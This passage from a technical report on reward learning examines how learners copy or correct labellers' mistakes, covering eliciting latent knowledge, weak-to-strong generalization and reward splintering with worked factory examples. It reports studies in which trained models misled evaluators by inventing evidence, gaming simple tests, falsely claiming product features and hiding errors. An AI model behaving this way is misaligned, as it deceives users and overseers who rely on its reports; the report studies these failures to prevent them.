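In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse what happens when a proxy reward omits attributes that matter to a person. Lang and colleagues point out that a reward based on someone's limited information about the world could have this flaw.

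The harm from the omission depends partly on whether the attributes compete for the same resources. Suppose a machine manufactures rubes, with a budget of 10 units per object to divide between red dye, $d$, and palladium, $m$. The owner's value is $\ln d + \ln m$. The machine starts by spending 2 units on dye and 8 on palladium, for a value of 2.77. Its reward counts only redness, so it shifts spending from palladium to dye. This benefits the owner at first, and the value rises to 3.22 when the split is even. After that, the value falls. It is about zero with 9.9 units on dye and 0.1 on palladium, and it falls without limit as spending on palladium approaches zero (own calculation).

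This result assumes that both attributes matter, that a shared budget forces a choice between them, that nothing stops the machine from using less and less palladium, and that the owner's loss grows without limit as the palladium disappears. If dye and palladium had separate budgets, the machine would gain nothing by cutting back on palladium. If the owner's value were $\sqrt d + \sqrt m$, the loss would be limited, with the value falling from 4.47 at the even split to 3.16 with no palladium. With either value function, a test that stopped at the even split would make the reward look good.

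### Crediting the label to what the labeller believed

The robot hand suggests a repair. If the learner knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, it can treat the approval as approval of grasping and reward that instead. (The next section discusses whether a capable learner would do this unaided.)

Lang and colleagues describe beliefs as probabilities over entire sequences of events. As they acknowledge, people don't think this way about complicated environments. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. Their belief model has four parts:

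- $\Omega$ is the set of features the labeller cares about.
- $\Lambda$, the ontology, gives the true strength $\lambda(\xi)$ of each feature in every possible course of events $\xi$.
- $\mathcal{E}$, the feature beliefs, gives the strength $\epsilon(o)$ that the labeller thinks each feature has when they see observation $o$.
- $\mathcal{V}$, the valid rewards, is the set of feature values that the learner is willing to consider.

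If $R$ lists the value of each feature to the labeller, then

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding the results. $G(\xi)$ is the true return and $G_{\mathcal O}(o)$ is the grade the labeller gives. The learner looks for an $R$ in $\mathcal{V}$ that explains the grades given what the labeller believed, then applies the same $R$ to the features that were actually present.

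Several different $R$ may explain the grades. Two of them give identical grades if their difference lies in the kernel of $\mathcal{E}$, written $\ker\mathcal{E}$, which contains every change in feature values that makes no difference to any grade. The uncertainty this leaves about the true return, which Lang and Forré call the ambiguity, is

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

To find it, we take every change that leaves the grades alone, discard those that $\mathcal{V}$ rules out, and work out what the rest would do to the true return. A belief model is complete if the answer is always nothing. (Features that always agree in training can also cause ambiguity, even if the labeller sees everything.)

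In one example, a person grades computer code by its security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They see four pieces of code and don't notice that one has a security flaw. Because they believe none of the code has such a flaw, their grades contain no information about how they value security flaws, and a reward that adds points for these flaws fits the grades perfectly.

Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the person does notice makes the belief model complete. The learner can then work out the value of every feature, even though the person still misjudges the earlier code. In general, this works if the true feature list of anything that might happen is a weighted sum of the feature lists in the labeller's beliefs. Labellers can therefore make mistakes, as long as the learner has an accurate model of those mistakes and the labellers sometimes notice each feature that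 matters.

Knowledge about $\mathcal{V}$ can make up for missing grades. In another example, a learner needs a child's grades for four stories to find out how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons. If it already knows that her values for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite, three grades are enough.

### What two grades reveal about palladium

In the factory, let $w_c$ be the value of redness and $w_m$ the value of palladium, and give blue and vanadium no value. The labeller's beliefs are 0.9 and 0.1, as before, and the learner knows them. The labeller sees only colour, so the grades are

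$$\text{red: } w_c + 0.9\,w_m \qquad\qquad \text{blue: } 0.1\,w_m$$

If the labeller gives red objects 0.9 and blue objects 0.1, the only solution is $w_m = 1$ and $w_c = 0$, which means the labeller wants palladium and doesn't care about colour. If the grades were 1 and 0, the solution would be $w_c = 1$ and $w_m = 0$, which describes a labeller who wants red objects for a shop window. The learner can therefore tell these two labellers apart even though neither has seen inside an object (own calculation, like the others in this part).

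The inference is fragile, though, because it assumes that a worthless object gets a grade of zero. If the labeller gives every object a few extra points, the learner has three unknowns and only two grades to infer them from.

It also depends heavily on the 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the labeller believes 0.8 and 0.2, and grades accordingly. A learner that assumes 0.9 and 0.1 will infer $w_m = 2$ and $w_c = -1$. It will still rank palladium above vanadium among objects of the same colour, but will value a blue object with palladium at 2 and a red one at only 1.

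Lang and colleagues prove, for their version of the model, that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But how much the error grows depends on how clearly the beliefs distinguish possible rewards. This labeller's beliefs about colour and metal are so closely linked that an error of 0.1 is too big.

Most preference data consists of comparisons, which reveal less than grades. Comparing a red object with a blue one reveals at most the difference between their grades, $w_c + 0.8\,w_m$. Each of these rewards gives a difference of 0.8:

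| Value of redness | Value of palladium | Red with palladium | Red with vanadium | Blue with palladium | Blue with vanadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three rewards rank a red vanadium cube and a blue palladium egg differently, and further comparisons by colour won't settle which ranking is right. Lang and Forré note that comparisons are as informative as grades, up to a harmless constant, if the feature strengths add up to the same total for everything the learner considers. Here the believed strengths add up to 1.9 for a red object and 0.1 for a blue one, so this condition isn't met. Lang and Forré expect the same problem with the internal representations of large neural networks.

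The learner therefore needs either a further assumption or another kind of comparison. If it can assume that colour has no value in itself, then $w_c = 0$ and a difference of 0.8 means $w_m = 1$. Otherwise, the factory could test the metal in two red objects, tell the labeller the results and ask which they prefer. If one contains palladium and the other vanadium, the difference is exactly $w_m$.

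A second supplier could also help. If the labeller thinks that only half of the second supplier's red objects contain palladium, comparing the two suppliers' red objects gives a difference of $0.4\,w_m$. In both cases, the colour stays the same while the labeller's belief about the metal changes.

### A test with simulated labellers

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on the two installation examples. They calculated how often a simulated labeller would prefer each log to every other, and fitted two rewards, one in the standard way and one that took the labeller's beliefs into account. They then worked out the best policy for each. The table shows what the agent did after installing the driver or Python. The penalty for hiding an error or producing a detailed log was 1.

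| Task | Chance of success | Labeller's belief about a silent log | With standard RLHF | With the labeller's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | hidden failure, 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | hidden failure, 0.9 | tries CUDA openly | stops (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | quiet success, 0.9 | stops | installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | quiet success, 0.1 | asks for a detailed log | installs quietly (best) |

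Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version with beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In the first row, the log is ambiguous because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error. The labeller's choices therefore determine only a weighted average of the values of these two possibilities. If the labeller thinks they are equally likely, adding 100 to one value and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of the labeller's choices (own calculation). The learner can therefore learn a reward that favours hiding errors, even if it knows exactly what the labeller believes.

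The second row has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its success to luck. So the real evidence for the repair is the two NumPy cases, where the feedback determines the return up to a constant. The researchers also varied the beliefs and costs to see when standard RLHF would switch policies. For CUDA, the switches all came where the theory predicted, and for NumPy there were four exceptions.

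Each environment was tiny, with only 28 pairs of distinct sequences to compare. The labeller followed the assumed choice rule perfectly, and the learner was told the labeller's exact beliefs. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works, but it can't show whether anyone could describe a real person's beliefs well enough to use it.

### Belief models that are only roughly right

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when the learner can use a belief model other than the labeller's true one. One model covers another if, for every reward the second allows, the first allows a reward that produces the same grades and the same true returns. If a model covers the labeller's true model and is also complete, the learner can use it and still recover the right return. However, a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the one it replaces.

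The example is a two-by-two grid with a hand and a button, where the hand should press the button. The evaluator watches from below, so the upper and lower squares look the same. The evaluator cares only about where the hand is relative to the button, not which way round the grid is. The learner distinguishes all sixteen arrangements of hand and button.

The learner's model still covers the evaluator's, and it is complete if the learner accepts only rewards that stay the same under rotations and reflections of the grid. Without that restriction, a reward could add a point for pressing in one arrangement and subtract one for pressing in its mirror image. The two arrangements look identical from below, so this change would never affect the evaluator's grades.

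For more realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained network's internal representation of the full record of what happened as the ontology. For the feature beliefs, the learner needs a version of the network that misses whatever the labeller misses. The learner fits a weighted sum of this version's internal features to the labeller's grades, then applies the same weights to the original network's features.

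They suggest making the less informed version by showing the network only what the labeller saw, by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a copy from earlier in its training, when it was less capable.

The first is ordinary RLHF except that during training the reward model receives what the labeller saw rather than the full record. This should be enough when the labeller's only problem is missing information. In the factory, the reward model would be trained on photographs of the objects and given the metal detector's readings later. For this to work, the network would have to assign about the same probability as the labeller does to a red object containing palladium, and represent palladium inferred from a photograph in the same way as palladium found by the detector.

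If the labeller sees everything but doesn't understand all of it, the learner needs one of the other two methods. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A network asked to think like a typical evaluator may give the answers the evaluator would give while its internal features still represent the truth. The paper reports no experiments with any of the three methods. They recommend starting with simulated labellers, whose features and beliefs the researchers would know.

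### People who simplify the task

People can also misjudge a task they see in full. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) builds on evidence that people often save mental effort by planning with a simplified version of a task that leaves out some details, which the paper calls a construal. A learner that watches them and assumes they considered every detail may misunderstand what they want.

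In an invented example, someone in a maze can go to either of two goals, and each step reduces their reward by 1. Goal A is 3 steps away through a notch in a wall, or 12 steps away around it. Goal B is 6 steps away. The person doesn't realise they can walk through the notch, and goes to B. A learner that assumes they know about the notch concludes that B is worth at least 3 more to them than A. But the person thinks A is 12 steps away, so they would choose B even if A were worth up to 6 more. If A is worth 4 more, the learner gets their preference backwards (own calculation). Seeing them make the same choice repeatedly would only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

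The paper reports an error of this kind in its hardest case, where the person does not understand notches. An algorithm that infers only the person's reward gets it very wrong, with high confidence. An algorithm that also models the person's construal infers the reward correctly. It matches the behaviour of the human participants more closely too, which is some evidence that people also take one another's construals into account. The paper describes its setting as simple, so the method may not work as well on tasks that people can simplify in many different ways.

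The two papers by Lang and his co-authors assume that the learner already knows the labeller's beliefs, or has a model that covers them. In the concept alignment paper, the learner tries to estimate the labeller's simplified view along with the reward. In a 2018 paper, Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a learner can't infer both a person's values and how they choose actions without further assumptions.

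The factory example has a similar problem. Grades of 0.9 and 0.1 could come from a labeller who values palladium at 1 and thinks it is much more common in red objects. They could equally come from a labeller who values palladium at 1 and redness at 0.8, and thinks 10% of objects of either colour contain palladium (own calculation).

The simplest way to tell these labellers apart is to ask them what percentage of red objects and of blue objects they think contain palladium. The learner needs their honest answer, even if it is wrong. Suppose the first labeller says 90% of red objects, but a laboratory test finds palladium in only 70%. If the learner used 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would conclude from the same grades that redness is worth 0.2 to this labeller, who doesn't care about redness at all (own calculation).

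## Whether the learner copies the labeller's mistakes or corrects them

A belief model takes a lot of work to build, and it would be unnecessary if a capable learner could tell from the labels alone what the labeller was trying to mark. Some researchers hope that ordinary training will partly achieve this. Others expect a capable learner to keep getting better at predicting the labels the labeller gives, including the mistaken ones.

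Suppose the factory wants palladium and the learner has a metal detector as well as a camera, but the labeller still sorts by colour. After training, the learner might rely on the detector or on colour.

### What is true and what the labeller would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, give the case for expecting the learner to copy the labeller's mistakes. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge from the forecast whether the diamond will be safe. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the picture. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal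 state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". The labels are people's answers in cases simple enough for them to follow.

Two different reporters fit these labels. A direct translator answers from whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree as long as people can follow what happens. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. In the conveyor belt example, to answer "Is there palladium inside?", the direct translator would use the detector and the human simulator would use the colour.

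Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator doesn't, while both fit perfect labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues think a small error rate might be tolerable if some other part of training favoured the direct translator. For example, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 could be tolerable if the reporter needed only 10,000 examples. To get the error rate that low, they suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and training a critic to point out how people might be wrong.

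Labels from someone better informed can rule out some reporters that copy a labeller's mistakes, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that would fool an observer, and then labels the results truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would make errors in training, but one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would not. That second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands. In the factory, labels from a laboratory would rule out sorting by colour, but not a reporter that predicts the laboratory's results. Such a reporter would probably be good enough for buying palladium, as long as nothing on the belt could fool the laboratory.

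### Why the intended concept might be easier to learn

A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions about everything in the video, while a direct translator only has to locate the concepts in the question. This suggests that a preference for simple reporters would favour truthful ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, have a similar hope for large pretrained models. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge, at least roughly, whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to draw out an ability the model already had.

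Christiano and colleagues find a gap in the simplicity argument. A human simulator's complexity depends only on the human, but a direct translator must become more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor works with atoms, for example, the direct translator may have to be very long to get from atoms to the number of people in a room. They are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, since a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they don't have a version that always works. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could get that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose between explanations that fit the video.

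The online essay *Some thoughts on human abstractions* questions whether the learner would have the right concept at all. People decide what is a tree by some rule that a good enough fake can fool, and a model trained to predict what people write benefits from representing that rule, including its mistakes. The concept of what is actually a tree, as people would judge it after learning much more biology, is much less useful for predicting them. The model might still learn this concept because it helps predict the rest of the world, and using it might be easier than simulating a person. The essay presents this possibility as a major remaining reason for optimism, but says that the concepts of very capable models are likely to drift further from human ones.

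Whether the learner copies the labeller's mistakes or corrects them depends on how easily it can use the intended concept compared with whatever produces the mistakes, not only on how capable it is. A small linear learner is enough to show this.

### A learner that finds the metal and then loses it

Code colour as $c = \pm 1$ again, with red positive, and metal as $m = +1$ for palladium and $-1$ for vanadium. The two agree in 90% of objects, so the average of $c \times m$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The labels are always $c$. The camera gives the learner $c$, and the detector gives it $2m$, a signal twice as strong. The learner's score for an object is

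$$f = w_c\,c + w_m\,(2m)$$

and the sign of the score decides the bin (this example and its numbers are own calculations).

With both weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. For colour the average of $c \times c$ is 1, and for the detector the average of $2m \times c$ is 1.6. The score after this step is therefore proportional to

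$$c + 2 \times 1.6\,m = c + 3.2\,m$$

The metal outweighs the colour, so the learner gets the metal right every time, even though no label depended on metal. As training continues, the learner reduces its remaining error on the objects where colour and metal disagree. Only the weights $w_c = 1$ and $w_m = 0$ eliminate this error. The table shows the two parts of the score with a step size of 0.01, averaging over all objects at each step.

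| Step | Colour's part of the score | Metal's part of the score | Matches the label | Right about the metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 90% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 100% | 90% |

At about step 147, the learner switches from correcting the labeller's mistakes to copying them. Its accuracy measured against the labels rises from 90% to 100%, so an engineer who checks progress that way has good reason to keep the later version, even though it is wrong about one object in ten.

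If the detector's signal is as strong as the camera's, the first step gives $c + 0.8\,m$. Colour stays ahead after that, so the learner copies the labeller throughout and stopping early doesn't help. With a signal of strength $s$ and an average product $\rho$, metal starts ahead only if $s^2\rho > 1$. At 90% agreement, a signal 12% stronger than the camera's is enough. If the signal is twice as strong, metal starts ahead only when colour and metal agree in more than 62.5% of objects. A labeller who was right only 60% of the time would therefore mislead this learner from the start.

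Whether the learner copies a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the labeller tried to label by metal but pressed the wrong button at random 10% of the time. The score that best fits those labels is $0.8\,m$, which sorts every object correctly, and longer training does no harm if there are enough labels. The learner can copy colour-based mistakes because it can see the colour, but it can't predict random ones.

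### Small models that label for large ones

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the hope for correction by using a small language model as the labeller and a larger one as the learner. They first trained the small model on true labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes and all, and trained the large model on those. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but much of the later work uses this design. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

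$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner with the labeller's labels} - \text{labeller}}{\text{learner with true labels} - \text{labeller}}$$

In one of their side experiments, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled pictures to train a newer vision model. The newer model reached 64.2% with those labels and 74.9% with true ones, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was $7.6/18.3$, or 41.5%. A PGR of 0 means that the learner did no better than its labeller.

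| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best results with extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | often above 50% for the largest learners | nearly 80% |
| chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest labellers, above 40% for some small gaps | higher when intermediate models passed the labels up in steps |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | about 30–40%, partly by using true labels to decide when to stop |

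The learners nearly always did better than their labellers, but the results were weakest for reward modelling, the task most like learning a reward from human choices. The 80% figure came from a method that rewards the learner for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the label. With the smallest labeller and largest learner, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to that figure.

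When the gap in size was large, the learner's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak instead of the end raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak required true labels. Stopping when the learner best matched the small model's labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower, for much the same reason as on the conveyor belt.

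Burns and colleagues describe the experiment closest to the colour-only labeller in an appendix. They took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained the labeller on only some of them. The learner had all of the labeller's features and more, so it could reproduce the labeller's rule exactly, and it did not do substantially better than the labeller. When they replaced the labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the learner did much better than its labels.

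Burns and colleagues also made copying as easy as possible by adding the small model's label to every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence method it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. They point out that this could matter for future models. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes easily. In the main experiments, larger learners copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, but none of the learners had been trained to predict small models.

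Human mistakes also don't look very random, so a learner can't be relied on to average them away. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two sets of human ratings was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### What the theorems assume about the labeller

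Many of the newer theoretical results compare how wrong the labeller is with how much the learner disagrees with the labeller. The simplest version is Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the functions that the learner can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set, and that the true function is one of them. If the learner settles on the function closest to the labels in squared error, then

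$$\text{learner's error} \le \text{labeller's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

If we switch off the conveyor belt's camera and leave only the detector, the best fit to the colour labels is $0.8\,m$. The labeller's average squared error about the metal is 0.4, the disagreement between learner and labeller is 0.36, and the learner's error is 0.04. The learner sorts every object by metal, however long it trains. With the camera on, the disagreement shrinks to zero during training, and so does the guaranteed improvement (own calculation). Hiding the feature that causes a mistake can therefore force a correction, but someone has to know that it is a mistake. If the factory were supplying the shop window, the colour labels would be correct, and switching off the camera would ruin a good learner.

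*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the disagreement result to other measures of error, under certain assumptions. Its bounds for classification also show that the labeller must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training can make the learner overfit the labels. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer require the learner's functions to form a convex set. They find that improvement is more likely when the learner approximates the labeller's posterior mean, a kind of average over possible labellers. For squared error, they give a sufficient condition for this approximation, which a larger learner can help to meet. Averaging removes mistakes peculiar to one labeller, but not mistakes that all the labellers share, such as sorting by colour.

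*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the learner always does better than the labeller. In its example, the models tell cows from camels, and cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Both models can represent the animal itself, but the labeller's features mix it with more information about the background than the learner's do. The labeller trains on examples of which a fraction $\eta_\ell$ have an unusual background, then labels new examples of which a fraction $\eta_u$ do.

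If the two fractions are equal, the learner always beats the labeller given enough labelled examples, and by more when their background features differ. If the fractions differ, the learner can fail to improve even with unlimited examples, and the improvement tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows. The proof covers linear regression without a penalty on the weights, normally distributed features, and datasets that grow in proportion to the models. It also assumes that both models could represent the true answer exactly, so the labeller's mistakes come from having too few, noisy examples. A labeller who can't detect metal doesn't meet this condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the learner would beat the labeller in the factory, even if the fractions were equal.

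When the fractions differed, Liu and colleagues consistently improved the learner by retraining it on the examples it was most confident about. They tested this on several image benchmarks with ten pairs of models.

Other results do cover labellers that lack features, though in an idealised form. In a random feature network, the features are fixed random functions of the input and training only adjusts their weights, so a wider network has more features. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a narrow labeller and a wide learner of this kind. In the best case, the learner's error scales as the square of the labeller's, so reducing the labeller's error tenfold would reduce the learner's about a hundredfold. This assumes the best possible training for the labeller, ReLU units, a target made of a single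 type of wave pattern on a sphere, and features that behave statistically like Gaussian ones. With other stopping times or mixed targets, the improvement can be smaller or vanish.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the labeller unlimited training data, so all its errors come from the limits of its features. Earlier work on the same model used early stopping to make the learner improve on such a labeller, and this paper shows that limiting the learner's width can also work. According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), a penalty on large weights can let the learner's error follow a better scaling law than the labeller's. Like the conveyor belt learner at step 100, these learners benefit from not fitting the labels completely. None of these papers covers a labeller who ignores one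 particular feature that the learner could use to predict every mistake.

The same pattern appears in a network that learns its own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a linear convolutional labeller and a two-layer ReLU learner. The data contain signals of varying difficulty and noise unrelated to the label. When data are plentiful, the learner corrects labels early in training, but training for too long can make the learner worse. When data are scarce, whether overfitting is harmful depends on how much data there is.

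A learner can be said to surpass its labeller without correcting the labeller's mistakes. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the learner learns the feature for the labeller's one task and, if training stops early enough, keeps what it had already learned about other tasks. It surpasses the labeller because the labeller had learned nothing about those other tasks, but it isn't necessarily more accurate on the task they share.

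### Approval that rises without correctness

Experiments with human labellers look less hopeful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on rewards meant to reflect human judgement, then had people judge answers from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. In every case, approval rose much more than correctness, which barely changed.

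| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| reading questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

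The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

The researchers based the programming reward on test results rather than human labels. They had noticed that evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness, so it was a better predictor of those judgements, as colour was in the conveyor belt example. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other systems.

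*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem with shopping advice. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. In one case, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when none did.

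Liang and colleagues then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating, and satisfaction and utility rose together. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, but how it represents the products must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, or the chatbot could still gain by misleading people. A language model replaced the human raters during training, but a study with real people also found that the method improved both satisfaction and utility. In the factory, the equivalent would be to melt down each object before asking the labeller which bin it belonged in.

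*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after training on feedback, up 48% from before. On its shopping benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more frequent. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) each rose by about 4%.

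Even a reward that corrected most of the labellers' mistakes might leave a few for the trained model to exploit. The results therefore show that the learned rewards kept enough mistakes to cause harm, but not how many they had copied.

### Counting the mistakes they share

The learner is most likely to correct the labeller's mistakes when the labeller is usually right, the learner can easily pick up the intended concept, and training stops before the learner fits every label. It is also likely to correct them when it can't predict them at all. It is more likely to copy them when they follow a feature it can see and training continues until it fits the labels. A person who always sorts by colour is therefore close to the worst kind of labeller for a learner with a camera, because the learner can see colour and use it to predict the mistakes.

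Both outcomes are possible, so it makes sense to measure which one happened, but the learner's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell. Suppose the labeller and the learner are each right about the metal 90% of the time. If the learner copies every mistake, the two agree on all objects, and the learner gets all of any 100 objects that the labeller got wrong wrong too. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of objects, and the learner gets only about 10 of those 100 wrong (own calculation).

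The most direct measurement is the share of the labeller's known mistakes that the learner repeats. Burns and colleagues tracked this for their small models. In the factory, a laboratory would test about 300 objects to find 30 that the labeller had put in the wrong bin. If the learner repeats none of those 30 mistakes, its true copying rate is probably below 10%, at 95% confidence (own calculation). Repeating the test on versions of the learner saved during training would show whether it had been right earlier, as at step 100. The laboratory's results need to be kept out of training.

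A learner that copies mistakes in its answers may still represent the truth internally. Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a linear classifier to a large model's internal features. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model was trained on a small model's flawed labels and 78% afterwards, so the training had made the truth easier to read out. A model trained fully on true labels was right 82% of the time. But reading a model's internals isn't always reliable. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, and it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers in their experiment.

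Even if nobody can find out the truth in individual cases, patterns across many answers may reveal that a learner is copying the labeller. Christiano and colleagues imagine a harmless-looking action that often leads to tampering with the vault's camera. The predictor has learned this, but people don't know it. When the action is taken, there is a 49% chance of tampering and an independent 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so both happen about 0.5% of the time. The diamond looks safe on video about half the time, and a learner that copies human judgement can't tell why. It reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The strong negative correlation is evidence that the learner is basing its answers on the video rather than on what happened in the room. Christiano and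 colleagues don't regard this test as a full solution, because a more sophisticated learner could adjust its answers to remove the correlation.

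## Noticing that features have come apart and deciding what to do

Counting the mistakes that a labeller and a learner share takes time and a laboratory. An agent that is already at work has to decide where to put the first red egg, and it will do better if it can tell that its labels don't determine where the egg belongs. Armstrong and others have proposed ways for a learner to detect this by itself and then either ask about it or act cautiously.

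### What the disagreement would cost

Armstrong gives a measure of splintering in *Reward Splintering for AI Design*. He considers many reward functions $r$ that roughly agree with the labels and gives each one a weight

$$f(r) = \exp\big(-d(r,R) - c(r)\big)$$

where $d(r,R)$ is how far $r$ departs from the labelled reward $R$ on the training examples, and $c(r)$ is how complex $r$ is. If $m(r)$ is the most an agent could expect to get by maximising $r$ alone, the measure is

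$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term adds up what an agent could achieve with a separate plan for each reward. The second is what it could achieve with a single plan for their weighted mixture. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if one plan is best for every reward. When the difference exceeds a threshold, which Armstrong does not specify, the agent concludes that its reward has splintered.

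Suppose the conveyor belt machine can make one of three batches: 10 red eggs, 10 blue cubes or 6 red cubes. The rewards "count red" and "count cubes" fit its labels equally well (this report's own calculation, like the others in this part).

| Batch | Count red | Count cubes | Equal mixture | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 red eggs | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 blue cubes | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
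| 6 red cubes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each reward can reach 10 alone, but their mixture can reach only 6, so the measure is 4. If the machine can make only the 6 red cubes, the measure is 0, even though the two rewards still assign different values to red eggs.

These figures use weights that sum to 1, but Armstrong's weights don't, so his formula gives an average only if the result is divided by the total weight. Without that division, the measure would be 0.8 instead of 4 if both rewards had a weight of 0.1, and a threshold chosen for one set of candidates could be far too high or too low for another.

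If the weights are probabilities, the measure, which is 4 here, is also the most that the machine can expect to gain by asking the labeller which reward is right. Without asking, it can be sure of 6 by making red cubes. If it knew the right reward, it would get 10 in either case. The machine should ask if doing so would reduce its total by less than the expected gain. If the labeller answers wrongly 5% of the time, the expected total after asking is 9.5, so the gain is 3.5. If the labeller is wrong 40% of the time, the machine gains nothing by asking, because the expected total is 6, the same as for making red cubes.

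The measure depends on how the rewards treat mistakes. Suppose a sorting machine earns a point for each red object in the rube bin under one reward, or for each cube in that bin under the other, and loses nothing for mistakes. Putting every object in that bin is then the best plan under both rewards, so the measure stays at 0 however many red eggs arrive. If the machine instead gains a point for each object in the right bin and loses a point for each object in the wrong one, every red egg adds 1 to the measure.

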